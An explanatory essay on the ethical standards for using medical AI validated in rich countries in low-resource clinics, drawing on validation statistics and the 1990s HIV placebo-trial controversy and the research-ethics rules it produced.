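# Using Medical AI in Low-Resource Clinics When It Was Validated Elsewhere: Ethical Standards

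## The decision, and what validation does and does not show

Medical AI is software that uses information about a patient, such as an X-ray or a clinician's notes, to inform care, for example by estimating risk, suggesting a diagnosis or proposing treatment. Companies and universities in a few countries build most of it and test it on patients near them. Health services elsewhere then have to decide whether to use it. Many of these are low-resource settings, meaning they are short of staff, equipment, medicines or money. Most such settings are in low- and middle-income countries, though an underfunded rural clinic in a rich country can be one too. The ethical question is what these services should require before they rely on a tool that nobody has tested on patients like theirs.

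Suppose a district hospital has an X-ray machine, a few clinicians and no radiologist. The clinicians read the films themselves, or send them to the capital and wait. A company offers software that scores chest X-rays for signs of tuberculosis. It has performed well in hospitals in Europe and East Asia, but there are no results from the district. Such offers are common. *Leveraging teleradiology with artificial intelligence* (Humphreys, 2025) describes a team from a Mumbai company that carried a battery-powered X-ray unit up the trekking route to Everest base camp in 2022. On the way, the team screened consenting villagers for tuberculosis and other lung problems, using AI to read the images.

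Several bodies have a say in whether the district accepts the software. A national regulator decides whether the company may sell it for this purpose, and may rely on an earlier American or European clearance. The health ministry must weigh paying for software in forty districts against paying for nurses and drugs, and the tuberculosis programme must be able to treat the people the software would flag. The hospital's managers need to know whether it works with their machine and their staff. A donor may be paying, perhaps for only a few years. An ethics committee must judge whether any proposed study of the software treats its participants fairly. Approval from one body does not answer the others' questions. A regulator's licence, for example, does not show that the software will help in this district, though a busy manager could easily read it that way.

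Sometimes a clinic network makes the choice largely by itself. Penda Health, a Nairobi social enterprise with more than 100 clinical officers, added an early assistant built on a large language model (the kind of AI behind chatbots) to its electronic records. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (2025) describes how clinicians clicked a button during a visit to get feedback on their notes or plan, and made every decision themselves.

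Staff shortages make such offers hard to refuse. Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, cite about 0.3 physicians per 1,000 people in sub-Saharan Africa, against an average of 3.9 in the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. In Kenya, much primary care therefore falls to clinical officers, who hold a three-year diploma and often have no senior colleague to consult. Radiologists are scarcer still. Marey, Ambrozaite and colleagues (2025), in *A perspective on AI implementation in medical imaging in LMICs*, repeat earlier figures of 60 radiologists for Tanzania's 58 million people, or nearly a million people each, and one per 500,000 in Pakistan. They also work mostly in cities. In Kenya, 76% of radiologists work in urban areas, while 74% of the population lives in rural ones, according to *Programmes for pathology*.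 *Optimizing Chest X-ray Referral Using Clinical Metadata* notes that in Uganda and similar places, other health workers with varying training often read chest films. According to *Radiologist workforce challenges and the burden of image interpretation in Ghana*, an X-ray report in South Africa can take ten days, and most films never get one.

The shortage of trained staff means that a decent tool could help more, but also that the person who would notice its errors is missing.

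### How developers build and validate a tool

Developers start with a large set of past X-rays, each paired with a radiologist's opinion or, better, a laboratory result. They train the program by adjusting its internal numbers until its scores match those answers. They use a second set of cases to choose between versions. Finally, they run the finished program once on a third set that they kept back. This step, called validation, measures how well the program performs on patients it was not trained on.

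If the held-back patients come from the same hospitals as the training cases (internal validation), a good result means that the program has not merely memorised its examples. Testing it on patients from a different hospital or country (external validation) gives some idea of how well it works with other machines and other people. If the answer key consists of radiologists' opinions, validation measures agreement with radiologists, who also miss tuberculosis.

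Rokach (2026), in *The Clinical Trial Pipeline Reveals the Next Wave of Artificial Intelligence*, sorted 8,532 registered AI studies by how close they had come to real care. The earliest stage, retrospective validation on old records, had 3,259 studies. Another 1,802 were at the next stage, silent running, in which the tool produces results for current patients but clinicians don't see them. Together these stages make up 59% of the total, and studies at either stage cannot show whether clinicians would act on the output or whether patients would be better off if they did.

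### What the numbers mean

Suppose the company tested its software on 1,000 people with a cough, of whom 100 had tuberculosis. The software gives each X-ray a score from 0 to 100, and somebody has to choose a threshold, the score above which it flags a patient. At a threshold of 50, it flags 90 of the 100 people with tuberculosis and 180 of the 900 without it.

Sensitivity is the share of ill people the tool flags, here 90 of 100, or 90%. Specificity is the share of well people it leaves unflagged, here 720 of 900, or 80%. Positive predictive value is the share of flagged people who are ill, here 90 of 270, or 33%, so two of every three people the clinic calls back do not have the disease.

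Raising the threshold reduces false alarms but misses more people who are ill. If the hospital moves from testing people with a cough to screening whole villages, where perhaps 1% are ill, most of the software's alarms at the same threshold will be false.

| Per 1,000 people | Threshold 50, 10% ill | Threshold 70, 10% ill | Threshold 50, 1% ill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ill people flagged | 90 of 100 | 75 of 100 | 9 of 10 |
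| Well people flagged | 180 of 900 | 90 of 900 | 198 of 990 |
| Sensitivity | 90% | 75% | 90% |
| Specificity | 80% | 90% | 80% |
| Positive predictive value | 33% | 45% | 4% |

The software is the same from the first column to the last, but the patients differ. In the third case, a clinic with few confirmatory tests would use nearly all of them on people without the disease. A company's figure for positive predictive value is therefore of little use unless the reader knows how common the disease was among the people the company tested.

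Two further measures appear in almost every company's file. The area under the curve, or AUC, sums up performance over all possible thresholds. It is the chance that a randomly chosen ill person scores higher than a randomly chosen well one: at 0.5 the software does no better than a coin, and at 0.9 it ranks the pair correctly nine times in ten. It is useful for comparing products and of little direct use to a clinic, which has to work at one threshold. Calibration is agreement between predicted risks and observed rates. If the software gives 100 people a 20% risk, about 20 should turn out to be ill; if only five do, it overstates the risk fourfold. A tool can have an excellent AUC and be badly calibrated, because ranking people correctly does not require getting their risks right. (Tuberculosis programmes also speak of "threshold calibration", by which they mean choosing the threshold, a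 different matter.)

Accuracy, the share of all people the tool classifies correctly, is the least informative of these measures. In the first column it is 81%, but software that flagged nobody would score 90%.

Sensitivity often turns out to be lower than expected. A warning system for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, was in use at more than half of US hospitals when outside researchers checked it. It missed 67% of patients with sepsis, a sensitivity of 33%, while raising alerts on 18% of all hospitalized patients. This happened even though the tool was built and used in the same country. Abulibdeh, Cajas Ordóñez and colleagues (2026) cite the case in *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*. Averages can also hide poor performance in one group. Marey and colleagues describe a model whose sensitivity fell by up to 33% in younger patients,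 probably because the training data included few of them.

Even an accurate local measurement of 90% sensitivity does not show that patients get better, because a flagged person still has to come back, take a confirmatory test and receive drugs. Abulibdeh and colleagues reviewed all 1,357 AI devices that the US Food and Drug Administration had authorised by 5 December 2025 and found registered trials for 34. In 28 of those, the main result was accuracy or another substitute for health outcomes. In three, it was an outcome that directly affects patients, such as death, serious illness or loss of function. Manufacturers may hold other studies that they never published, but hospitals cannot use those to judge a device.

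High expert ratings of an assistant's advice do not guarantee better patient outcomes. In the Kenyan trial by Agweyu and colleagues, run in Penda's clinics with a later version of its assistant, experts rated 92% of 1,000 sampled urgent alerts as definitely or mostly safe and appropriate, but treatment failures did not fall significantly.

Validation also applies to a specific version of a model. *The widening evaluation gap in medical large language model research* (Bin Tareaf, Al-Rajab and Loucif, 2026) found that the median randomised trial of a medical language model tested one released 21 months before the trial was published. Half of the trials did not identify the version tested. A clinic that buys today's version because of such a trial is relying on evidence about a different product.

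### Why the evidence comes from elsewhere

*Sources of bias in artificial intelligence that perpetuate healthcare disparities* (Celi, Cellini and colleagues, 2022) is the source of the often-quoted figures on where medical AI gets its data. It reports that 40.8% of datasets came from the United States and 13.7% from China, based on 505 papers published in 2019 whose data sources the team checked by hand. These shares are rough, since the American share was 49% in one half of the sample and 33% in the other. But only two of the 505 papers used data from sub-Saharan Africa, one from Zambia and one from South Africa, and the region is underrepresented by more than sampling error could plausibly explain.

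About three quarters of public collections of abdominal CT scans come from the United States, Canada and Europe, according to the 2026 review *State of abdominal CT datasets*. *A scoping review of artificial intelligence as a medical device* covers eye-image software on sale in Europe, Australia and the United States. A quarter of the 192 validation datasets came from countries the World Bank lists as low- or middle-income, but China supplied 27 of these and India 15, leaving about six from all the others.

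The pattern holds for tools already in use. *Characterizing patients who benefit from mature medical AI models* (Chen, Li and Lin, 2026) covers 171 studies, published up to January 2024, of AI in working health services. More than half of the tools came from China, the United States, South Korea and Germany. High-income and upper-middle-income countries supplied 95.1% of the patient groups, lower-middle-income countries the remaining 4.9%, and low-income countries none.

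Chen and colleagues' comparison of AI with clinicians bears directly on the district. Where patients came from the same country or city as the tool's development data, the AI was right 82.9% of the time and clinicians 77.3%. Elsewhere, the figures were 74.1% and 76.3%. In lower-middle-income countries, the AI scored 76.7% and clinicians 82.2%, a difference that was not statistically significant. Chen and colleagues treat this as rough parity, which could still be worth having where clinicians are few. That seems generous, because with eight or so studies, a gap of five and a half points could easily be real without reaching statistical significance.

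Trials are concentrated in a few places. Han, Acosta and colleagues (2024), in *Randomised controlled trials evaluating artificial intelligence in clinical practice*, found 86 published up to November 2023. The United States ran 27 and China 26, while Malawi, Rwanda, Bangladesh and Viet Nam had one each. Registries also list unfinished studies, and analyses of them differ on which country or region leads. Kwon (2025), in *Beyond the Growth*, searched the World Health Organization's platform, which pools more than 20 registries, and found that China accounted for 35.6% of country participations and the United States for 8.5%. Only 8.7% of those trials ran in more than one country. Rokach used the American registry and a far broader definition of an AI study, and found that Western Europe led with 33%, followed by North America with 27% and East Asia with 21%. Africa had 2.2% and South Asia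 1.0%. The choice of method affects which country or region ranks first but barely changes the position of Africa and South Asia.

Research on language models has grown fastest but is no more evenly spread. Bin Tareaf and colleagues mapped 11,628 papers from January 2023 to June 2026. American and Chinese teams led 44% of them. Teams in sub-Saharan Africa led 43, none of which used a randomised, controlled or otherwise prospective design. That count of zero may already be out of date, because the Kenyan trial appeared on 26 June 2026, though it is a single trial in one private network around one city.

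### Routine care or research

The district hospital could start using the software in routine care next Monday, or it could set up a study of it. The clinic might look much the same either way, but different rules apply. Research is usually defined as a systematic investigation meant to produce knowledge that is useful beyond its participants. It requires ethics committee review, participants' consent (unless the committee waives it) and a protocol fixed in advance. Trials are also publicly registered. Device law, purchasing rules and clinicians' ordinary duties govern routine use. Quality improvement, in which a service measures and adjusts its own work, falls between the two and usually has lighter supervision.

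Penda's clinics have used almost the same tool in both quality improvement and research. They first ran it through some 40,000 patient visits as a quality-improvement study. A registered trial then randomly assigned 103 clinical officers to work with or without it and enrolled 9,691 patients. Agweyu and colleagues logged 570 encounters as departures from the protocol because a clinical officer who had not consented to the study was involved, which in routine care would have been an ordinary shift change.

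Under this arrangement, a hospital that wants to compare the software with present care in 500 patients needs a committee's approval, while one that uses it on 50,000 without comparing anything may not. The standard defence is that a clinician in routine care aims at the patient's good, whereas a researcher also wants data, and this second aim needs oversight. That defence works when there is good reason to think the tool helps the patient. But this is doubtful when nobody has tested the software on similar patients, and the 50,000 then bear the risk without anyone learning from it. Rokach adds that many hospitals introduce language-model tools as quality improvement, which needs no registration, so failures there may never become public.

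The district faces these questions in roughly this order. It first has to settle what it owes patients who would get better care in a richer place, which researchers and ethicists fought over in the 1990s when HIV drugs were tested in poor countries. The answer affects whether the district compares the software with a radiologist it does not have or with the clinician now reading films alone. It needs that comparison to judge whether the European and East Asian results carry over and how much local retesting remains, including the choice of a threshold. A tool that passes on stored X-rays still has to be tested in a clinic with queues and power cuts. Legal requirements also apply along the way, and may come earlier than the hospital would like. Finally, the district has to decide who treats the people the software flags, who keeps checking the results, and who has the authority to switch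 it off.

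## The dispute over HIV drug trials in poor countries and the standards it produced

Much of what ethics committees now ask of trials comparing a new treatment with an old one in poor countries goes back to a dispute over one drug, zidovudine (AZT). Connor, Sperling and colleagues (1994), in *Reduction of maternal-infant transmission of human immunodeficiency virus type 1*, randomly assigned 477 pregnant women with HIV to zidovudine or a placebo. By 18 months, an estimated 8.3% of babies in the zidovudine group had been infected, compared with 25.5% in the placebo group, a reduction of about two thirds. The AIDS Clinical Trials Group ran the study as protocol 076, so the trial and its regimen are both called ACTG 076. American health officials recommended the regimen the same year.

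The regimen was hard to follow and even harder to afford. Women took the drug five times a day, starting between weeks 14 and 34 of pregnancy, and received it by drip during labour. The newborn then needed a dose every six hours for six weeks. Public Citizen, an American consumer group, cited wholesale costs of $614 and $895 a patient in its *Letter Concerning Funding of Unethical Trials Which Administer Placebos* to the US health secretary. In most poorer countries, that was more than ten times the yearly health budget per person, according to Steel's lecture *International Research Ethics* at the US National Institutes of Health (NIH).

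The World Health Organization convened a panel of experts, who judged ACTG 076 too expensive for developing countries. According to *Ethics in international health research*, they recommended testing a simpler regimen against a placebo. The main candidate was a short course of zidovudine, with one tablet twice a day for the last four weeks of pregnancy and more tablets during labour. In some versions, the baby received no drug. Researchers expected the short course to work less well than ACTG 076 and wanted to know whether it was better than no treatment, so they gave some pregnant women with HIV a placebo. At the time, doctors in the United States were giving such women zidovudine.

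### The double-standard objection

Peter Lurie and Sidney Wolfe of Public Citizen attacked these studies in September 1997, in *Unethical Trials of Interventions to Reduce Perinatal Transmission*. They counted 18 trials with more than 17,000 women. The two trials in the United States gave antiretroviral drugs to every participant, but 15 of the 16 in developing countries left some or all women without them.

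The sponsors answered that women at these sites would have received nothing anyway, so a placebo matched the local standard of care. Lurie and Wolfe replied that "nothing" was not a standard of care. Pregnant women with HIV in Côte d'Ivoire went untreated because of the drug's cost, not because doctors had judged from the evidence that they were better off without it. A sponsor with a research budget could remove that obstacle for its own participants, and Public Citizen noted that the manufacturer usually supplied the drug to such trials free of charge.

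The group also estimated that the trials would lead to 1,504 avoidable infections. It multiplied the 10,028 women who would go without a proven drug by the 15-point difference in transmission in ACTG 076's updated results (22.6% against 7.6%). This total assumes that vitamin A, vaginal washing and the other untried measures in some trials had no effect. Counting only the placebo groups, the estimate was 714.

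Lurie and Wolfe supported research on cheaper regimens but wanted researchers to use equivalence trials, which test whether a new treatment is at most slightly worse than one already known to work. They calculated that a placebo-controlled trial needed about 500 women and an equivalence trial about 620. If that was right, the researchers were exposing hundreds of babies to a fatal infection to avoid recruiting about 120 more women.

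The *New England Journal of Medicine* published the article alongside an editorial by its executive editor, *The Ethics of Clinical Research in the Third World* (Angell, 1997). Angell started from equipoise, the requirement that investigators have no good reason to think one arm of a trial is better than another. On this view, once a treatment is known to work, the control group must get it. The Declaration of Helsinki, the main international code for medical research, then promised every participant the "best proven diagnostic and therapeutic method". Angell thought that replacing "best" with "local", though seemingly a small change, would open poor countries to research that sponsors could never carry out at home.

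Angell also compared the sponsors' reasoning to the defence of the Tuskegee study, in which the US Public Health Service observed 412 poor African-American men with untreated syphilis until 1972, decades after penicillin became available. There too, researchers had said the men would not have been treated anyway. The comparison offended many people in the field, and two members of the journal's editorial board resigned, according to Studdert and Brennan's *Clinical trials in developing countries* (1998).

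### The defence

The directors of the NIH and the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), whose agencies paid for nine of the trials, replied within weeks. In *Ethical complexities of conducting research in developing countries*, Varmus and Satcher (1997) rejected the Tuskegee comparison. They argued that a trial has to look for a treatment the population could realistically use, and that the ACTG 076 regimen was not one and had not been shown to work in those settings. They also argued that a placebo group would give a definite answer about safety and effectiveness in the setting where the treatment would be used.

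The case for a placebo control is better than its critics allowed. A health minister with a small budget had to decide whether to buy the short course or spend the money on something else, and so needed to know how much better it was than the care women were getting. A trial against ACTG 076 would most likely have shown that the short course was worse, as everyone expected, and the minister would still have had to guess how much it improved on existing care. That guess would have been unreliable because untreated transmission varied so widely, from 13% to 48% according to Public Citizen's own letter. If 10% of babies became infected on the short course, the benefit might be large or hardly any, depending on the local untreated rate.

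Defenders also pointed out that host governments had asked for or supported the trials, that ethics committees in both the sponsoring and host countries had approved them, and that the women had consented. Some called the critics imperialists for overruling all of these people. Studdert and Brennan, of Harvard, accepted that such approvals are necessary but noted that officials and researchers in the host country often have their own interest in seeing a study go ahead.

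### What the trials found

Shaffer, Chuachoowong and colleagues (1999), in *Short-course zidovudine for perinatal HIV-1 transmission in Bangkok, Thailand*, randomised 397 women at two hospitals to the short course or a placebo. The women did not breastfeed. The short course halved transmission, with 18 babies infected in the zidovudine group and 37 in the placebo group.

A parallel trial in Côte d'Ivoire tested the same tablets in women who breastfed. *Short-course oral zidovudine for prevention of mother-to-child transmission* (1999) estimates a 37% reduction in transmission at three months, with a margin of error from slight harm to a 63% reduction. The investigators had enrolled 280 women when they stopped the study in February 1998, after the Bangkok results arrived. The same results led a team in Uganda to drop the placebo groups from its trial.

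Marc Lallemant's team was running the one developing-country study that Lurie and Wolfe approved of. NIH officials had pressed for a placebo group, but the ethics committee at the Harvard School of Public Health rejected that design. As Lallemant, Jourdain and colleagues (2000) reported in *A Trial of Shortened Zidovudine Regimens to Prevent Mother-to-Child Transmission*, all 1,437 women, at 27 sites in Thailand, received zidovudine. The reference group got a simplified version of the ACTG 076 regimen, with tablets in place of the drip, starting at week 28 of pregnancy, and their babies were treated for six weeks. This version cost $174, compared with $800 for the original. The other groups had a shorter course for the mother, the baby or both. At the first interim analysis, transmission was 4.1% with the long regimen and 10.5% with the shortest, and the investigators stopped the shortest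 regimen.

| Trial | Comparison | Babies infected |
|---|---|---|
| ACTG 076, United States and France | Full regimen v placebo | 8.3% v 25.5% |
| Bangkok | Short course v placebo | 9.4% v 18.9% |
| Abidjan, breastfeeding women | Short course v placebo | 15.7% v 24.9% |
| Thailand, 27 sites, interim result | Long regimen v shortest | 4.1% v 10.5% |

In the final analysis, 6.5% of babies became infected with the long regimen, 4.7% when only the baby's treatment was short and 8.6% when only the mother's was. Lallemant and colleagues counted all three as equivalent because they had decided beforehand, weighing infections against cost, to accept an infection rate up to six percentage points higher than the long regimen's. That margin is generous, since a regimen that nearly doubled the 6.5% rate could still come close to passing. Even an equivalence trial therefore involves a judgement about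 how much worse a treatment can be and still be acceptable for people with less money.

Both sides claimed that trial results had proved them right. The title of Treatment Action Group's *CDC/Thai Vertical Transmission Results Silence Critics* gives the defenders' view, while the full title of Public Citizen's *New England Journal of Medicine Study Proves Mother-Infant HIV Prevention Trials* (2000) claims that researchers could have run the trials without a placebo.

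The defenders were closer to the truth about trial size than Lurie and Wolfe's figure of 620 suggests. Lallemant and colleagues calculated that they needed 1,398 mother–infant pairs, though for four regimens rather than two. The defenders' argument about speed looks weak. The Bangkok team enrolled its first women in May 1996 and had an answer in February 1998, while Lallemant's team enrolled from June 1997 and had its first answer in March 1999. Both took 21 months. But the Bangkok trial measured how much the short course helped compared with no treatment, and Lallemant's measured how much a slightly more expensive regimen would improve on the short course. Thailand needed the second comparison more, since the Harvard committee had already heard that something like ACTG 076 would soon be widely available there. In Côte d'Ivoire, the comparison with no treatment was probably still the urgent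 one.

Getting the answer in Bangkok meant 19 more infected babies in the placebo group than in the zidovudine group, and perhaps 24 more than if all the mothers given placebo had received Lallemant's long regimen. The second figure is rough because it compares two separate trials.

### What researchers owe a control group

Four positions came out of the dispute, and people still hold all of them.

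Angell, Lurie and Wolfe argued that the control group should get the best proven treatment wherever the trial takes place. Steel lists the moral reasons for this rule: researchers should avoid harm they can prevent, not use people merely as a means, treat participants equally and hold to universal standards. The most persuasive reason may be a practical one. A fixed rule is hard to weaken through negotiation, and the people negotiating usually want the study to happen. Public Citizen observed that members of ethics committees in poor countries mostly come from higher social classes than the participants, and that international studies bring their researchers prestige and sometimes salary. But the rule also prevents some studies that poor countries need and nobody else will run, and the people this harms go uncounted because they are never in a trial.

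Others held that the local standard is enough. In its simplest form, their argument is that a trial wrongs nobody if it takes away nothing they would otherwise have had. A woman in the Bangkok placebo group was no worse off than if the researchers had never come. This is a serious point, but it allows any government's neglect, or any company's price, to set the standard. In 2000 the philosopher Alex John London proposed asking what participants *should* otherwise receive rather than what they would receive. Various bodies have tried to say what that is: the care a country endeavours to provide nationally, the highest level attainable there, or whatever a fair process of setting priorities would fund. The ACTG 076 regimen cost more than ten times the yearly health budget per person, so it would probably fail that last test. But Studdert and Brennan cite a newspaper report from March 1998 that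 the price of zidovudine had fallen for mothers in poor countries, so the drug's unaffordability had been partly the manufacturer's decision.

Varmus and Satcher's argument grew into what Steel calls the "responsiveness" view. It allows less than the best treatment in the control group if the research responds to local health needs, if testing against the lower standard is scientifically necessary, and if the study does not undercut the care people already get. The short-course trials arguably met all three conditions. Under this view, researchers need a positive reason to test against a lower standard, which the "no loss" argument does not require. Critics say that research aimed at a second-rate treatment does not respond to anyone's needs, and that the effort should go into lowering prices and building clinics. Steel replies that both can go on at once, and that a second-best treatment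 can matter a great deal in the short term. Steel combines the two views, permitting less than the world's best treatment if the conditions on need and necessity hold, participants by default get locally appropriate care, and researchers engage the community.

Benatar and Singer (2000), in *A new look at international research ethics*, argued that the dispute had reduced "standard of care" to which drug the control group took, and had ignored whether the drug suited the women. Women in poor countries came to antenatal clinics much later in pregnancy, were often anaemic and malnourished, and had good reasons to breastfeed. Benatar and Singer also argued that American care did not deserve to be the model, since the United States was spending half of the world's health budget on 5% of the world's people. They proposed to aim for the highest standard achievable in each place, to negotiate reasonable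 limits, and to "ratchet the standard upward" over time. Their proposal is a better description than the other positions of how services improve, but it is much less useful to a committee that has to approve or reject a protocol, because it sets no minimum standard.

### The rules since 2000

The World Medical Association, an international federation of doctors' organisations, first sided with the critics. Its *Declaration of Helsinki* (2000) required researchers to test a new method against "the best current" methods, and allowed a placebo only where no proven method existed.

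Two years later the association loosened the rule in a note, printed with the World Medical Association's *Declaration of Helsinki* (2004). A placebo could now be acceptable despite a proven treatment if there were "compelling and scientifically sound methodological reasons", or if the condition was minor and the placebo group ran no additional risk of serious or irreversible harm. Since only one of these criteria had to be met, the note, read literally, allowed a placebo trial for a fatal disease if the methodological reason was good enough.

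In 2008 the association changed the "or" to "and", so a placebo trial had to meet both conditions. In the wording reproduced by Citizendium's *Declaration of Helsinki*, researchers needed a compelling methodological reason, and the patients on placebo had to face no risk of serious or irreversible harm. The 2013 revision extended the rule beyond placebos to any comparator "less effective than the best proven one". The 2024 revision changed "less effective than" to "other than" (Reiter, 2024, *DoH2013 vs DoH2024*), so the rule now also covers comparators whose effectiveness nobody has measured.

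The World Medical Association's current *Declaration of Helsinki* (2024) also adopts part of the responsiveness view. Research with people in situations of particular vulnerability must be "responsive to their health needs and priorities", and they must stand to benefit from it. But meeting these requirements does not justify a weaker comparator. The short-course trials would probably breach the Declaration today, since HIV infection in a baby is serious and irreversible. Their defenders' only remaining argument would be the one Varmus and Satcher made, that ACTG 076 was not "proven" for anaemic or breastfeeding women who came late to the clinic.

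The other main code comes from the Council for International Organizations of Medical Sciences (CIOMS). Under its 2016 guidelines, ethics committees must ensure that control groups receive an "established effective intervention". When one exists, researchers may use a placebo instead only if they have compelling scientific reasons and doing so adds "no more than a minor increase above minimal risk". This is stricter than Helsinki, because a harm can be more than minor without being serious or irreversible.

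### Trials withhold and deployment offers

Part of this dispute does not apply to a ministry that buys tuberculosis software, because the ministry is not running a trial. The Bangkok investigators had zidovudine on site and gave half of the women a placebo, whereas a district hospital that has no radiologist is not withholding one from its patients. Those patients have a claim on the health budget, but nobody is using them to produce knowledge for other people. The Helsinki and CIOMS rules on comparators therefore do not govern the purchase, but they apply as soon as the hospital sets up a study and randomises patients.

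The "no loss" test does carry over, and deployment can fail it. The district can now send films to the capital and wait for a radiologist to read them. If managers stop sending films once the software arrives, patients lose an expert reading, even if a slow one. The software's false alarms may also use up laboratory tests that patients with obvious symptoms used to get. In either case, the hospital cannot defend the software as an offer to people who had nothing, because patients have lost care they used to have.

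The double-standard objection applies in part to medical AI. It holds only when a better treatment exists elsewhere and is too expensive for the patients in question, which is not true of every weak comparator. *The ethics of using placebo in randomised controlled trials* gives the example of a trial of primaquine, a drug that prevents relapses of vivax malaria. Primaquine is cheap, and rich countries have nothing better, so a placebo group in a poor country raised no double standard. Chest X-rays are more like zidovudine. A patient in Paris gets a radiologist and a patient in the district does not, mainly because of money. Whoever could close that gap has the most to justify, such as a government or donor that funds software because it costs less than training radiologists. Whether software is acceptable in the meantime depends on the case for cheaper, less effective treatment, which is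 a separate debate.

Who chooses the comparator matters in both settings. In the Thai trials, a short course of zidovudine halved infections compared with a placebo, but a nearly identical course left more than twice as many babies infected as the long regimen did. A sponsor free to choose the comparator could have presented the short course as a success or a failure without misreporting any numbers. In the 1990s that choice at least passed through a WHO panel, host ministries and two sets of ethics committees, and critics still thought it favoured the researchers. A company selling software usually picks the comparator itself, and no committee has to review the choice unless there is a study.

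The analogy between drugs and AI is weakest on the point where Angell was most confident, that results carry over from one population to another. Angell thought it safest to assume that people everywhere respond similarly to the same treatment, unless there is a specific reason to think otherwise. This held up fairly well for zidovudine. The short course seems to have worked in Abidjan too, though breastfeeding may have reduced some of the benefit. Software depends on human biology, but also on the X-ray machine, how staff position patients and which diseases are common locally. Chen and colleagues found that AI was right less often away from where its developers had gathered their data, which is a specific reason not to assume that it works equally well everywhere.

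Much of the anger in 1997 arose because the ACTG 076 regimen worked and the women in the placebo groups did not get it. A trial of the software is easier to justify if nobody knows whether it works in the district, because patients whose films a clinician reads unaided are then not going without a proven benefit. A sponsor may still owe them something better than a lone clinician, such as a laboratory test for everyone in the study, which researchers need anyway to learn who is ill.

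Studdert and Brennan suggested that when a treatment has worked anywhere, investigators who want a placebo group should have to show some real doubt about whether it works at their own site. A company selling medical AI to a hospital has to show good grounds for confidence instead, because the hospital will use the software on everyone. If a ministry asks for a local study, the company cannot reasonably argue that its European results settle the matter, and then argue that local conditions are too different to judge when the software does badly.

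### Less care is not the same as less proof

The dispute is easy to misapply to medical AI because people confuse a lower standard of care with a lower standard of evidence. Under a lower standard of care, patients get something less effective than the best available elsewhere, while a lower standard of evidence means that decision-makers are less sure what the treatment does. Short-course zidovudine after the Bangkok trial was a lower standard of care supported by good evidence, since it was known to be less effective than the ACTG 076 regimen, and roughly by how much. Giving breastfeeding women the full ACTG 076 regimen in 1995 would have provided the best care in the world, but with no direct evidence that it would protect their babies.

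The dispute in the 1990s was entirely about the care that trial participants received. Nobody on either side proposed giving out the short course untested because the women were poor. Public Citizen wrote that it did not object to randomised trials in themselves, and the defenders wanted placebo groups because they thought these gave the firmest evidence. A company or ministry that cites this episode to justify skipping local tests misreads it, because the sponsors gave some participants less care in order to get stronger evidence.

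Angell also discussed another study in the same issue of the journal, a Ugandan trial of drugs to prevent tuberculosis in people with HIV. It too had a placebo group. Angell argued that whether this was ethical depended entirely on how strong the earlier evidence was, and that it was irrelevant that Uganda offered no preventive treatment at the time.

Poverty can be a good reason for accepting a lower standard of care. A ministry with a fixed budget may do more good with a weaker AI tool in forty districts than with radiologists in two. But that reasoning only works if the ministry knows roughly how well the tool detects tuberculosis.

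A reasonable argument for accepting weaker evidence in poor places is that waiting causes deaths. If the software would find 20 extra patients a month in each district, holding it back from forty districts for a six-month study would delay 4,800 diagnoses. But this assumes that the software works, which the study is meant to test. Where the present service is very bad, a tool with uncertain benefits can do less damage, and a ministry can reasonably act on weaker evidence. That applies equally to a hospital in a rich country whose service is very bad. The harm from waiting is also a reason to do quick studies rather than none. The ministry could start the software in twenty districts and compare them with the other twenty, which would halve the number of delayed diagnoses and show whether the software was worth paying for.

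The Declaration of Helsinki supports the same conclusion in its passage most relevant to deployment, which allows a doctor to try an unproven intervention on an individual patient when approved options are inadequate and the patient cannot join a trial. The intervention should then be studied for safety and effectiveness. The passage covers only individual patients and does not authorise a national programme, but it would be odd to require less for thousands of patients.

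The meaning of equal standards is less obvious for evidence than it was for drugs. Public Citizen relied on a 1993 CIOMS guideline that ethical standards abroad should be "no less exacting" than in the sponsor's own country. If a French hospital bought the software because of results in French patients, a Ugandan hospital given the same results would still lack evidence about its own patients, which the French hospital had. One could call this equal treatment because both hospitals received the same results, but that would be less accurate.

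Practice in rich countries is also a poor benchmark for medical AI. The ACTG 076 regimen was the best treatment in the world, so asking for what Americans got set a high standard. But American hospitals now use many AI devices that no registered trial has tested, and a health ministry that demanded only what those hospitals demand could end up with very little evidence that a device works.

In the Bangkok trial, treating about eleven women with the short course prevented one infection, and any health ministry could compare that figure with the price of the tablets. For the tuberculosis software, the equivalent would be the number of extra patients who start treatment for every thousand X-rays taken in a district like this one. A company's validation file does not normally include this figure.

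## Does something beat nothing? Choosing what to compare the tool with

The number of extra patients the tuberculosis software helps depends on what would have happened to them without it. People who want medical AI introduced quickly in poorer countries often assume that these patients would have received no care. Vota (2025) argues in *When Does NOT Using AI in LMIC Healthcare Become Unethical?* that the real choice in many low- and middle-income countries is between AI-assisted care and no care. On this view, withholding AI there will soon be as hard to defend as withholding any other life-saving treatment.

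The argument has three premises:

1. Patients in these places now get little or no expert care.
2. The tool makes mistakes, but it does more good than harm.
3. Withholding it therefore leaves patients worse off than they would be with it.

If all three are true, a ministry that holds the software back for local testing harms the people it means to protect.

Malawi has roughly one radiologist per 8.8 million people, and Vota (2026), in *Compute Reality of Artificial Intelligence in Global Health LMICs*, calls it negligent to refuse AI for reading images there. *Contextual bias, the democratization of healthcare, and medical artificial intelligence* (2022) is more cautious. It treats wider access to care as the greatest moral promise of medical AI, worth far more than improving the best care in rich countries, but it also describes the unreflective use of rich-country tools in poorer ones as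 dangerous, because the patients and clinics differ so much from those in the training data. Somebody who holds this view can accept that Malawi needs wider access to care and still doubt that refusing AI there is negligent.

### The case for cheaper, less effective treatment

Philosophers have worked out this kind of argument most carefully for drugs. *The ethics of expanding access to cheaper, less effective treatments* (Persad and Emanuel, 2016) discusses stavudine, an HIV drug that controls the virus but can damage nerves, change where the body stores fat and cause a dangerous build-up of lactic acid. In 2013 the World Health Organization (WHO) advised poorer countries to use treatment based on tenofovir instead. Tenofovir-based treatment cost about $150 per person a year and stavudine-based treatment cost $60, so the money for two patients on tenofovir would pay for five on stavudine.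 At most 15 million of the 35 million people with HIV were getting any treatment.

Persad and Emanuel (2017), in *The Case for Resource Sensitivity*, added the example of a doctor who screens women for cervical cancer in both Chicago and Botswana. In Chicago she sends cells to a laboratory for two tests. In Botswana she dabs the cervix with acetic acid, looks for lesions and freezes any suspicious ones. The Botswana method is less accurate, but it is much cheaper, needs no laboratory and gives an immediate result, so women do not drop out while waiting.

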